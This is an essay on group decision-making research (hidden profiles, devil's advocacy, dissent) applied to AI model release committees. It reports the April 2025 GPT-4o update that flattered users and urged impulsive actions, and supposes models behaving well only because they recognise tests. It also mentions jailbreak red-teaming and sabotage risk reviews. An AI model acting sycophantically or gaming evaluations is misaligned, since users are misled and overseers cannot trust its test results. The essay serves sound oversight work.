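*Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a popular summary of the research, reports that people are more likely to mention facts only they have when the group is told who knows what, or when members are asked to recall relevant information before the meeting. The chair of a release meeting could begin by saying that one member ran the biology tests and another read the complaints from early users, so that everyone knows whom to ask. The summary covers how much people share, so it is not evidence that their decisions improve.

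Teams also tend to share more information when their discussions are structured in more general ways, such as by telling members to discuss all the information before deciding or using a format that makes sure everyone takes part. Across 13 studies, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a correlation of 0.41 between this kind of structure and information sharing.

Husted Medvec, Berger and colleagues (2004), in *Is a Meeting Worth the Time?*, recommend collecting information privately from members during the meeting, to bring out unshared facts and facts that contradict the favoured view. Each reviewer could take five minutes to write down every reason against release that the others might not know, and someone could then read out the whole list. That person probably shouldn't be the launch manager, because, as Husted Medvec and her colleagues acknowledge, an executive sometimes uses a meeting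 to push a decision through, not to learn from it.

Nicholson and colleagues credit two remedies with improving both the exchange of facts and the decision. One is to have the group rank all the options instead of picking one, which Hollingshead tested in 1996. The other is to have members think about how events might have turned out differently. Ranking may work because the group has to discuss even the options that nobody favoured at the start. A release committee that ranked all its options would at least have to discuss a delay before rejecting it.

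There is better evidence for waiting to state preferences. *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) reports four experiments in which some participants learned at the start what the other group members preferred. These participants were less likely to solve the hidden profile, because they paid less attention to the facts that followed. This was true even when one of the other members favoured the right answer. The last experiment repeated the result with groups meeting face to face. It involved 60 groups of three students, according to *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* (Jarrett, 2010). Nicholson and colleagues, citing Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch's 2012 article, give success rates of 22% for groups that exchanged preferences first and 55% for groups that did not.

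Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90% of group discussions begin with members saying what they prefer. A chair who opens a release meeting by asking each person "go or no-go?" is doing exactly this. It costs nothing to ask for facts first. (Real disagreement among members helps as well, as Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, though Stasser and Titus saw no benefit from it.)

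This advice seems to conflict with the finding that people forecast better if they make their own estimates before they talk. Writing down a number is a way of forming a preference, and the students who wrote down a preference after reading a single list did badly. A committee can avoid most of the conflict if members submit their facts, read the full set, and then privately write their estimates before discussing them. Nobody has tested this exact sequence on a release decision, but the students who read all three lists before choosing followed the first part of it.

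A company whose AI agents already do much of its analysis might also have them pool the information, but it has reason to be careful about how it does this. *Consilience* (2026) reports that groups of language models reproduce many of the human failures when each model holds only some of the facts. A single model can solve the test problems in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) if it has all the facts. Newer models may be better at pooling, but giving one model the complete file would be safer than having several models each summarise a part and then confer. Someone would still have to make sure the file included stray findings such as last Thursday's odd result.

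### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. At first the case looks like a hidden profile, because some people inside the company had noticed that something was wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how the launch came about.

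Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experienced staff try the model by hand and tested it on a small number of users. The automated evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

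The people who made the decision therefore knew about the testers' unease but gave it less weight than the user data. Reading out every fact at the meeting would not have helped, since they already knew this one.

Other parts of the failure fit neither description. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But the launch process included no test for sycophancy, so nobody at the meeting had a measurement of it to share. The expert testers did not name the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Still, someone who knew about both the earlier discussions and the testers' unease might have asked whether the model seemed "slightly off" because it was too eager to please.

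The user data also deserved less weight than it received. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the user tests relied partly on the same ratings. A model that had learned to please people would get good ratings whether it was helpful or merely flattering. Good results were therefore weak evidence against sycophancy, while the testers' impressions came from a different source.

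OpenAI wrote its account a week after the launch, when the outcome was known, and did not report how many testers had doubts or how strongly they expressed them. Their unease deserved more weight if testers rarely say such things about updates that turn out fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behaviour problem, and testers call 80% of those updates slightly off. If they say the same about 40% of the good updates, the remark raises the chance of a problem from 10% to only about 18%. If they say it about 5% of the good updates, the chance rises to 64%. A company that records testers' remarks before each launch can find out which rate is closer to the truth.

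OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block the launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when user tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early.

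OpenAI's commitment on qualitative signals directly addresses the discounting of those signals. But OpenAI did not say how strong a signal must be or who decides, so the same executives could again find the same unease too slight. A firmer rule would let a set number of expert testers delay a launch until someone had investigated their concern.

The warning signs before the July 2026 Hugging Face incident seem to include a case of each failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that one internal team saw worrying behaviour a month before an alert reached on-call staff, who judged that they did not need to stop the test. The alert went unheeded, while the team's earlier observations may not have reached the people who needed them.

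The most promising remedy for a discounted warning is a second, independent observer. *Social validation in group decision making*, by Mojzisch, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, reports three experiments in which people gave more weight to facts that contradicted their preference when others confirmed those facts. Confirmation did not add weight to facts that supported their preference. When a tester says that a model feels wrong, the chair could ask a colleague who has not heard the complaint to spend a day with the model and write down what they notice. If the colleague also reports that the model agrees with everything, the committee will find the first tester much harder to dismiss. If the colleague notices nothing, the committee has delayed its decision by a day but has at least learned something about how much to trust the original remark.

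## Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry: what the experiments measured

Asking a colleague to check a tester's complaint works only if a tester has complained. If everyone on a committee expects the launch to go well, the chair may have to arrange opposition. Management researchers have studied two formal ways of doing this since the late 1960s. In devil's advocacy, a person or subgroup criticises the proposal without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, a person or subgroup presents a counterproposal built on opposite assumptions, and the group debates both proposals. Cosier, who ran many of the experiments, suggested in *Dialectical Inquiry in Strategic Planning* (1981) that a critique alone might bring the benefits of examining assumptions.

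Devil's advocacy usually improved the outcomes researchers measured, and dialectical inquiry did so less consistently. Those outcomes were mostly judges' ratings of business recommendations or the profits of simulated companies. Hardly any of the evidence concerns groups forecasting real events. The opposition also came mostly from people playing a role or from written material, rather than from people who sincerely disagreed.

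### How each method would run

Suppose a launch team tells a safety committee that its safeguards are sufficient against serious cyberattacks. Filters block harmful requests, a monitor flags suspicious accounts, and outside testers tried for two weeks to get past both but could not get past either.

Researchers compared the conflict methods with two more ordinary procedures. In the expert approach, the committee receives the team's recommendation and reasons, then decides. In a consensus discussion, members talk until they can all accept one decision, and nobody is assigned to oppose it. A committee that reads a staff report and then discusses it combines the two.

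Chanin and Shapiro (1982), in *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies*, divided devil's advocacy into four steps. For the cyberattack claim, they would look like this:

1. The launch team writes its proposal, including the assumptions behind it.
2. The team presents the proposal to the committee.
3. The critic attacks it. The testers had two weeks, but attackers will have months. The monitor may miss an attack that someone spreads over fifty accounts. The critic doesn't have to say what the company should do instead.
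4. The team revises the proposal to deal with the objections, and the committee decides.

The critic would have objected to any model, so the existence of objections is no evidence about this one. The committee has to judge whether each objection is correct, which may mean postponing the decision while someone checks.

Dialectical inquiry requires a second team and more preparation:

1. The launch team states its plan and the assumptions on which it depends.
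2. The second team takes the same test results and reverses the important assumptions. It might assume that attackers will be more persistent than the testers were, and that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. It then works out what the company should do if this is true, such as releasing the model only to a few hundred vetted customers.
3. Each team presents its plan and explains how it interprets the evidence, and the committee debates the assumptions.
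4. The committee agrees on a set of assumptions and builds a final plan from them, which may match neither proposal.

Dialectical inquiry comes from a field study that Richard Mason published in 1969. *An empirical investigation of dialectical inquiry in group problem-solving technologies* (Simko, 1992) recounts how Mason found two groups of executives in one company with almost completely opposite views of how to run it. Mason presented both cases and showed that every piece of the company's operating data could support either plan. The executives had thought they were arguing about the data, but their disagreement was about assumptions. The exercise would suit OpenAI's tests of Astra well, because Astra's lower number of serious flags would be expected whether it is better behaved than its predecessor or better at recognising a test.

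In later versions of the method, participants rated how important each assumption was and how certain they were of it. A release committee could use these ratings to focus on assumptions that are both important and doubtful.

The procedure can be short. In Chanin and Shapiro's version, three people each prepared a plan beforehand that conflicted with the others. They had up to 12 minutes to present the plans, 12 to discuss them and six to agree on common assumptions, then up to 45 minutes to complete the final plan.

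A counterproposal concerns what the company should do, whereas a critique can address the forecast alone. The committee in the example might compromise on a limited release without anyone changing their estimate of the risk. The second team may also grow attached to its own plan, much as debaters come to believe the side they have to argue. That might offset the launch team's optimism, but the committee's forecast won't necessarily be accurate if both teams are biased.

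### Learning to predict a number

The experiments most relevant to forecasting used a multiple-cue task, in which people learn to predict a number from several indicators. In Schwenk and Cosier's *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods* (1980), 96 business undergraduates worked individually to predict companies' price/earnings ratios (share price divided by annual profit per share) from measures of how easily a company could pay its short-term bills, how fast it sold its inventory and how much debt it had. Some students received only an expert's plan, some a plan and a critique, and others a plan and a counterplan.

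In this kind of task, the experimenter chooses how strongly each indicator is related to the answer and how much of the answer depends on chance, so accuracy is easy to score. If the indicators account for 60% of the variation in the answer, even someone who has learned the rule perfectly can't predict the other 40%.

Simko reports that Schwenk and Cosier concluded that a counterplan encourages people to choose between two contradictory sets of assumptions, while a critique encourages them to examine the expert's assumptions and develop their own from the data. Suppose the ratio depends on inventory, but the expert's plan predicts it from debt and the counterplan predicts it from the ability to pay bills. A student who picks either plan will predict badly, but one who has read only that the expert's advice is doubtful has a reason to look at the past examples again and may notice the inventory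 figures. In a release meeting, a debate over whether the filters are strong enough could likewise distract everyone from a weakness in the monitor.

Cosier had tested the same three aids in 1978, in *The Effects of Three Potential Aids for Making Strategic Decisions on Prediction Accuracy*. Chanin and Shapiro, who criticised the prediction experiments, summarised the results as showing that dialectical inquiry was worse than the other two aids or at best as good.

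A further experiment helps to separate the effect of the critique from that of the counterplan. In 1982, Schwenk added a condition in which students received both, which gave him every combination:

| | No counterplan | Counterplan |
|---|---|---|
| **No critique** | Expert approach | Dialectical inquiry |
| **Critique** | Devil's advocacy | Both |

Simko reports that the two conditions with a critique did better than the two without, so the critique seems to have helped whether or not students also had a counterplan.

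Chanin and Shapiro objected that Schwenk had "reinvented the wheel", because dialectical inquiry always involves criticising both plans. They considered his combined condition the real method and his "dialectical inquiry" just two sheets of paper. Their criticism of the label is fair, but it doesn't change the practical lesson that a committee that hears a second plan should also hear what is wrong with the first.

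The results also depended on the details of the task. In *Inquiry Method, Goal Difficulty, and Context Effects on Performance* (1980), Cosier found no significant overall difference between the two conflict methods. The context of the decision and the order in which people encountered the contexts seemed to matter when they used dialectical inquiry. Schweiger and Finger (1984) reviewed the multiple-cue research, found its results equivocal, and reported signs in their own data that the order of presentation affected performance. They thought this raised serious questions about how earlier studies had implemented the two methods.

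If people give extra weight to what they read last, a critique that always follows the plan will have an advantage unrelated to its content. Experimenters can address this by varying the order. A company that holds many release meetings could do the same by letting the critic speak first at half of them.

Simko describes another prediction study, by Cosier, Ruble and Aplin, in which 84 MBA students received advice that either conflicted or broadly agreed. The students found the conflicting advice more helpful, but it made no significant difference to the accuracy of their predictions. A committee's favourable opinion of its devil's advocate is therefore poor evidence that the advocate improved its forecasts.

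The students in the prediction experiments had no colleagues to persuade and no stake in the companies they studied. They also worked through many similar cases, whereas a release committee reviews new models one at a time. The experiments are good evidence that a written critique can lead an individual to reconsider, but they can't show whether it would change the mind of an engineer who built the safeguards.

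### Groups working on a business case

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan extended this research to groups in 1986, having MBA students analyse a business case by devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus. Judges who taught and researched management then rated each group's final recommendations and the assumptions behind them. The first two methods both produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at bringing assumptions to light.

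However, members of the consensus groups expressed more satisfaction, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to continue working together.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, ran a longer study with fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic planning. The conflict groups again made better decisions than the consensus groups, and their members reported more rethinking of their own assumptions but less acceptance of the group's decision. This time the two conflict methods didn't differ. With practice, groups made better decisions in less time and their members reacted more favourably, so a first meeting is a poor test of either method.

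Lower acceptance is a problem if it means that staff carry out a decision half-heartedly, for instance by neglecting a restriction they had argued against. But it may be appropriate when the evidence for releasing a model is only slightly stronger than the evidence against. If every committee member leaves such a meeting satisfied, the committee has probably lost sight of some good objections. Acceptance also differs from confidence in a forecast, since someone can accept a decision to release a model while thinking that it carries a 30% chance of trouble.

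Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared groups with their own members. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, and better recommendations than their best member. Dialectical inquiry groups also produced better assumptions than their best member. Consensus groups did not significantly improve on either their average or their best member. The results for the two conflict methods are encouraging for a company choosing between holding a meeting and asking its best expert, because it rarely knows in advance which expert will be best.

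In a later experiment, Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, gave a case problem to groups that met in person or communicated by computer. Groups using devil's advocacy considered more alternative solutions and chose a better recommendation than those using dialectical inquiry or the expert approach. Schwenk and Cosier's explanation would also fit this result, since dialectical inquiry requires an alternative plan, and people who already have two plans in front of them may feel that they only need to choose between them.

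Groups communicating by computer also considered more alternatives and were more satisfied with the process, but needed more rounds of voting to agree. A committee could therefore collect its options and objections in a shared document before it meets to decide.

These results are hard to apply mainly because the judges scored reasoning, not outcomes. Two committees might forecast the chance that outsiders break a safeguard within a month. The first says 20% and gives three reasons. The second, after an hour with a devil's advocate, says 40% and lists nine assumptions with a reply to each. A judge reading both reports before the launch could easily prefer the second. But if the true chance is 20%, the second forecast is worse, with an expected Brier score of 0.20 compared with 0.16 for the first (lower is better).

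Judges may also be rating a group's willingness to take risks. In 1980, Cosier and Aplin mailed a case to planners at the charity United Way, who each wrote a plan alone. Judges gave consistently low ratings to the plans written with dialectical inquiry and criticised their "excessive lack of risk-taking". Safety reviewers might have praised the same plans for their caution. Neither reaction would show whether the planners had estimated the risks correctly.

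### Profits in a simulated market

In business games, a computer calculates each team's profit, so no judges are needed. Cosier, Ruble and Aplin had 108 undergraduates manage a small retailer through eight rounds of decisions about things like prices and advertising. Simko reports that students given a plan and a critique made more profit in all three markets tested than students given a plan and a counterplan, or only an expert's plan. They made more than students given no planning advice in two of the three markets.

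Chanin and Shapiro used a larger game and got a different ranking. About 200 business students worked in 51 teams, and each team ran a simulated manufacturing company through twelve quarterly decisions, one a week. Each team had a president and three vice presidents, and in the dialectical teams the vice presidents had to prepare conflicting plans and debate them. The study is one of the closest to a release meeting because the researchers deliberately gave participants a "vested interest", meaning that they could sway the group's decisions and their personal rewards depended on the outcome.

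On average, the dialectical teams earned more than twice as much profit as the control teams, which could organise their discussions as they liked. The devil's advocacy teams averaged $808,000 and the controls $438,000. The dialectical teams sold more than the devil's advocacy teams and had lower costs per unit, but the differences between the two methods weren't consistently significant. In interviews afterwards, students who had used either method were more satisfied than the controls. Schweiger and his colleagues found the opposite. The results perhaps differ because having no procedure is more frustrating than a well-run consensus discussion.

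The profit results warrant some caution because the researchers assigned whole classes to each method, with only two classes per method. All the teams in each simulated market also seem to have used the same method, so if the teams in one market happened to compete less fiercely, they could all have earned more without making better decisions. The students had a stake in their company's success, but they had no reason to hide a danger from themselves, since a wrong forecast would lower their own profits within weeks.

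Simko later compared dialectical inquiry with consensus in a computerised game, in separate experiments with undergraduates, graduate students and managers. Dialectical inquiry did better. His own variant, dialectical exchange, performed about as well as dialectical inquiry, and participants perceived significantly less conflict. Much of the conflict in a structured debate may therefore be avoidable.

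The rankings might differ because participants did different things. In the retail game, dialectical inquiry meant reading two plans. In Chanin and Shapiro's game, people wrote the plans and argued over them face to face. Other studies used even more passive versions. In Schwenk's *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (1984), for example, participants received the expert's plan, with or without a critique or a counterplan, either in writing or on videotape. A company that gives its committee a written counterproposal but no debate would be copying the version with the weaker record.

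### Combining the studies

Charles Schwenk tried to settle the dispute with two meta-analyses. The first, *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989), reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same experiments. In the second (1990), he found that devil's advocacy was more effective than the expert approach. Dialectical inquiry did not reliably beat the expert approach on ill-structured tasks, where people disagree about both what the problem is and how to solve it. Neither devil's advocacy nor dialectical inquiry was reliably better than the other.

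These findings can easily occur together. In an invented example, devil's advocacy improves performance over the expert approach by 0.30 standard deviations and dialectical inquiry improves it by 0.20, each with an uncertainty (standard error) of 0.12. Only devil's advocacy clearly beats the expert approach, because its advantage is 2.5 times the uncertainty, compared with 1.7 times for dialectical inquiry, and researchers usually require about two. The gap of 0.10 between the methods is much too small to distinguish from chance. So the meta-analysis supports using a critic, but it doesn't show that a counterproposal is useless.

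Release decisions are extremely ill-structured because people disagree over which harms to count and how much risk is acceptable. This favours devil's advocacy, which also needs only a critic rather than a second team.

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies published since Mason's and concluded that case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry, while experiments favoured devil's advocacy. The experiments mostly used students, whereas the field studies used practising managers. He also noted that the experiments left out leadership, which played a part in the field studies. That omission is relevant to release meetings, where the critic may have to contradict the executive who sets their pay.

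The field studies are more realistic but can't show that dialectical inquiry caused the improvement. They had no comparison groups, and Mason and Mitroff themselves say the studies often began when a company had become disillusioned with its usual planning methods. Almost any new procedure might look good at that point, and managers who have spent days on one have reason to praise it.

According to Simko, Cosier argued in 1981 that planning research needed controlled experiments just as medicine does. Ian Mitroff, Mason's main collaborator, replied the next year that experiments may be best for choosing among options, but that dialectical inquiry may be best for discovering new ones. He saw the method as a way for people with a real interest in a problem to learn from one another, rather than to pick the best answer from a fixed list. Both had a point. A committee that can't decide between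 releasing a model and withholding it might benefit greatly from a debate that turns up a third option, such as releasing the model without its most dangerous ability. But the committee would still need an accurate forecast to decide whether that option is safe enough.

### Testing a critic on real forecasts

Only the multiple-cue experiments scored predictions against correct answers, and their participants worked alone on invented companies. A group can be badly calibrated even when its best guesses are good. The psychologist Scott Plous studied one form of this problem, giving ranges that are too narrow, in *A comparison of strategies for reducing interval overconfidence in group judgments* (1995). If a committee gives ranges it is 90% sure of for many quantities, such as the number of successful jailbreaks outsiders will report in the first month, about nine in ten of those ranges should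 contain the true figure. If only half do, the committee is overconfident.

This measure would be more useful to an AI company than a judge's rating, because a critic can't improve the score just by making a report more thorough. But a committee could include nearly every true figure in its ranges by making them too wide to be useful, so the company should also record how wide they are.

For yes-or-no events, a company could ask members for their probabilities just before and just after the critic speaks, and score both sets. If members say 5% beforehand and 20% afterwards, and the events really happen 20% of the time, the critic has improved the expected Brier score by 0.0225. Because luck also affects the scores, an improvement of that size would be twice its standard error only after about 115 independent questions. That would take three launches at 40 questions each, or somewhat more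 if several questions depend on the same safeguard.

The same record would reveal a critic who makes people gloomier without making them more accurate, however useful they had found the discussion.

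## Assigned critics compared with people who really disagree

The critics in most of those experiments were playing a part. Authentic dissent, in which the critic believes what they say, usually did more good than devil's advocacy in experiments that compared them directly. But an invested team may have nobody who disagrees, or nobody willing to admit it, and an assigned critic may then be the only one available.

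### What listeners know about the critic

Suppose an engineer tells a release committee that outsiders had too little time to test the safeguards. Her colleagues can listen politely and proceed without addressing the objection if the chair asked her to make it, but they have to address it if she believes it, because she will raise it again next week and may vote against the launch.

An assigned critic also has little reason to press the point. Sunstein and Hastie point out in *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from their 2015 book *Wiser*, that assigned critics have done their job even if the group refutes everything they say. As a result, these critics often fail to challenge the group vigorously.

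Listeners are partly right to treat sincere objectors and assigned critics differently. Like the testers' unease about GPT-4o, a sincere objection is itself evidence of a problem if the person rarely objects to safe models, whereas an assigned critic would object to any model. But a committee that dismisses the critic's reasons because of her role loses information, since a test that lasted only two weeks is just as much a concern when she points it out as when a sincere objector does.

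### The same arguments from a different critic

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, ran two experiments that kept the arguments the same and varied only what listeners knew about the critic. She describes both in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the first experiment, groups of four sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight options that rose in steps of $75,000 to "over $525,000". Every participant initially favoured less than $150,000. The researchers had scripted all the messages that each participant seemed to receive from the others. Two of the scripted members always agreed with the participant. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, argued for high compensation as a sincere opinion, or made the same arguments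 after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted how many were original rather than paraphrases of what others had written, and noted which side each one favoured. People who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most original thoughts and considered both sides. People who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position, which is called bolstering. Nemeth concluded that they seemed to be convincing themselves they had been right all along. But she compared them with people who had faced sincere dissent, so the result doesn't establish that a devil's advocate is worse than no critic.

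*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a devil's advocate helps more when listeners know what she really thinks. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds, and the dissenter was an accomplice who typed the same scripted comments in every condition. She was either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate. When she was an advocate, the others knew that she privately agreed with her arguments, knew that she privately disagreed with them, or knew nothing about her own view. Afterwards, participants proposed as many solutions as they could.

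Only the groups with a sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and their solutions were also more creative. The advocate's own view made no difference on any measure. The benefit disappeared when she had been asked to argue a position, even if everyone knew that she believed it. A chair who knows that one engineer has doubts about a model might therefore weaken the effect of her dissent by naming her the official critic, and it would be better to ask her what she thinks.

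These results fit the meta-analyses in which devil's advocacy beat an unopposed expert, because an assigned critic can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. But Nemeth measured thoughts and solutions, not accuracy. The experiments also tested only how listeners respond to a critic. Because the script was fixed, the sincere dissenter couldn't argue harder than the advocate, as she might in a real meeting, and neither could win the listeners over by answering a difficult question well.

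### Disagreement and the search for evidence

A committee that wants to release a model may also look mainly for evidence that supports release. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied this tendency in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, with 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations working in groups of three. In some groups all three people had individually favoured the same option, while in others one disagreed with the other two. Only some groups used devil's advocacy.

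Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to keep groups from preferring information that supported their favoured option. The groups' confidence helped explain the effect, which suggests that disagreement works partly by making people less sure of themselves. Lower confidence was useful here because it changed what information people looked for, but the researchers did not show that it improved forecasts.

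Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), summarizing their research on groups of two to seven people, reported that devil's advocacy reduced the bias, but less than real disagreement did. The bias appeared after a group had made a preliminary decision. It was stronger when members had started with the same preference, and stronger still when they were committed and confident. A committee that provisionally approves a launch and then orders one last round of tests is therefore choosing those tests when the bias is likely to affect its choice.

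Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt found no such bias in people who had just received bad news about an earlier decision. The results may differ because bad news gives people a reason to doubt their choice, whereas members of a like-minded group have just heard their colleagues endorse it.

### Disagreement when nobody has the right answer

Disagreement could help groups simply by making it more likely that somebody is right. To separate this effect from that of disagreement itself, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues ran a hidden-profile experiment in 2006 in which 135 groups of three students each chose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But in the hidden-profile groups, each member's sheet listed three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good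 and only two bad for each of the others.

The students wrote down their preferences, and the researchers used these to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed. The groups then discussed the candidates from memory.

| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and nobody favoured the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
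| Disagreed, and one member favoured the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| No hidden profile: everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. In one group that agreed from the start, the members stated their preferences and made their choice without mentioning any facts about the candidates. Groups with one dissenter succeeded about as often (44% of the time) as groups in which all three members preferred different candidates (43%).

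Someone who doubts that a release is safe can be useful even if her reasons are wrong. Suppose one committee member wants to delay a launch because she fears the model will help people build weapons, and another wants to restrict it because he fears cyberattacks. Both fears may be unfounded, but while checking them the committee could discover that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

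The evidence that dissent helps even when no one is right is fairly thin. The difference between 7% and 26% was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.044), and about three-quarters of the groups that disagreed without anyone favouring the best candidate still chose badly. In Stasser and Titus's original experiment, groups set up to disagree did no better than groups set up to agree (12% against 24%), though Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues note that many participants did not hold the preferences the design was meant to give them. The 62% may also slightly overstate how much dissent helps, because the researchers could not assign anyone to prefer the best candidate, and the students who did so despite a misleading set of facts may have been unusually good at the task.

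### When no real dissenter comes forward

The best argument for assigning a critic is that real dissenters are often absent or silent. People who think that a company's models are too dangerous to release may have left or never applied to work there. Others keep quiet. *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* cites research showing that some actual jurors voted with the majority although they privately preferred a different verdict.

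A formal role protects the critic, because nobody can accuse her of disloyalty for doing what the chair asked. Sunstein and Hastie add that it also frees her from thinking she must be wrong if everyone else disagrees. She can then mention a fact she would otherwise have kept to herself, which makes the role particularly useful in a hidden profile. Their favourite example is the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy made his brother devil's advocate. According to Irving Janis, this helped break up a premature consensus.

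An assigned critic might also encourage others to voice disagreement. In classic conformity experiments, people were much less likely to go along with a wrong majority when one other person disagreed with it. That person appeared sincere, so the effect may be weaker when everyone knows that the chair arranged the objection.

Sunstein and Hastie nevertheless conclude that a single devil's advocate is a poor substitute for real dissent. They prefer red teams, groups assigned to defeat a plan or build the strongest case against it, because several critics seem more credible than one. They also recommend giving the team clear incentives to find mistakes. Unlike an ordinary devil's advocate, a tester who earns a bonus for each confirmed way around a safeguard has a reason to persuade the committee that the workaround succeeds.

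A company may not have to choose between the two. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three repeatedly divide money between two alternatives. Escalation fell in groups whose members had disagreed at the start and who also used a devil's advocate. The role may therefore work best as permission to voice a disagreement that already exists. (Less escalation isn't always wiser, as the criticisms of Staw's experiment showed, and the researchers themselves discuss whether these groups behaved rationally.)

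### Dissent inside AI companies

AI companies have internal red teams. Anthropic plans to develop the one that attacks its safeguards until it is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report. It also plans to use red-teaming to test its methods for auditing its models' behaviour. These attackers are assigned to the job, but a working jailbreak is hard to dismiss as role-play, because it is evidence of a flaw whether or not the person who found it sincerely doubted the safeguards. A failure to find one is much less informative, because it may mean only that the team ran out of time.

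Attacking a safeguard is a narrower job than attacking the argument that a model is safe, which could be wrong even if every safeguard held. Anthropic's policy doesn't give any team the standing job of opposing that argument, but the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team does something close to it. Evan Hubinger announced the team in January 2024 to look for ways in which the company's alignment methods and tests could fail, and in 2025 it reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. People who choose such work probably believe in it, so they are closer to authentic dissenters than an executive who is assigned the role for an afternoon. But if colleagues expect them to object every time, they may come to discount their objections too.

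Anthropic's written feedback on draft Risk Reports is a better source of authentic dissent than assigned critics. The company asks reviewers for weaknesses but doesn't tell any of them to oppose the conclusion, so anyone who opposes it does so by choice. The executives who make the decision see the comments before they decide. But a reviewer could list every weakness in the report without saying whether she would release the model. The feedback form could easily include that question.

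Staff can also report concerns anonymously. The recipients must include an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command, and a board member if the report concerns that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect reporters from retaliation and to update the board every quarter. Nobody has assigned these reporters to object, so their dissent is authentic. But the channel covers breaches of the policy, so it doesn't cover an employee who thinks a risk is 5% when the official report implies 1%. Anonymity also prevents others from seeing that a person has the courage to hold a position and keeps defending it, which Nemeth thinks is part of what makes dissent effective.

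At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group approves the company's descriptions of how severe harm could come about, so a member who thinks the company has overlooked a danger must criticise a list the group itself approved. OpenAI has also overruled authentic dissent, launching the April 2025 update to GPT-4o even though some testers said it felt slightly off.

An organisation can also invite an opponent. The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and ended the traditional role in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it asked the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, though Nemeth suspects that it led to closer scrutiny of the evidence. Anthropic chooses its external reviewers for their independence, but it could also ask a researcher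 who has publicly opposed a launch to spend an hour with the committee.

### Language models as critics

A language model can raise objections without the career risk an employee might face, and it costs very little. By 2024, researchers had built a language model tool to play devil's advocate for groups, but the more useful experiments are recent.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three strangers a hidden-profile task in which they chose a candidate for a faculty job. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the online discussion. It could summarise what people had said, encourage quiet members to contribute or, when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly, argue for another option. The model did not know the candidates' ratings. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with a model and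 32.6% of those without one. Accuracy did not differ between groups where the model wrote to everyone together and groups where it wrote to each member privately.

The researchers did not test the devil's advocate separately from the summaries and encouragement. Their measure also rewarded agreement, because a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous. Groups with a model were much more likely to vote unanimously and sent about 60% more messages agreeing on a choice. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading the last dissenting member rather than finding the answer. That would be worrying in a release meeting, where unanimity can hide a justified doubt.

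Each member's facts also pointed to a different candidate, so these groups had the advantage of real disagreement alongside the assigned critic, as in the escalation study. An invested team whose members all want to launch would be a harder test.

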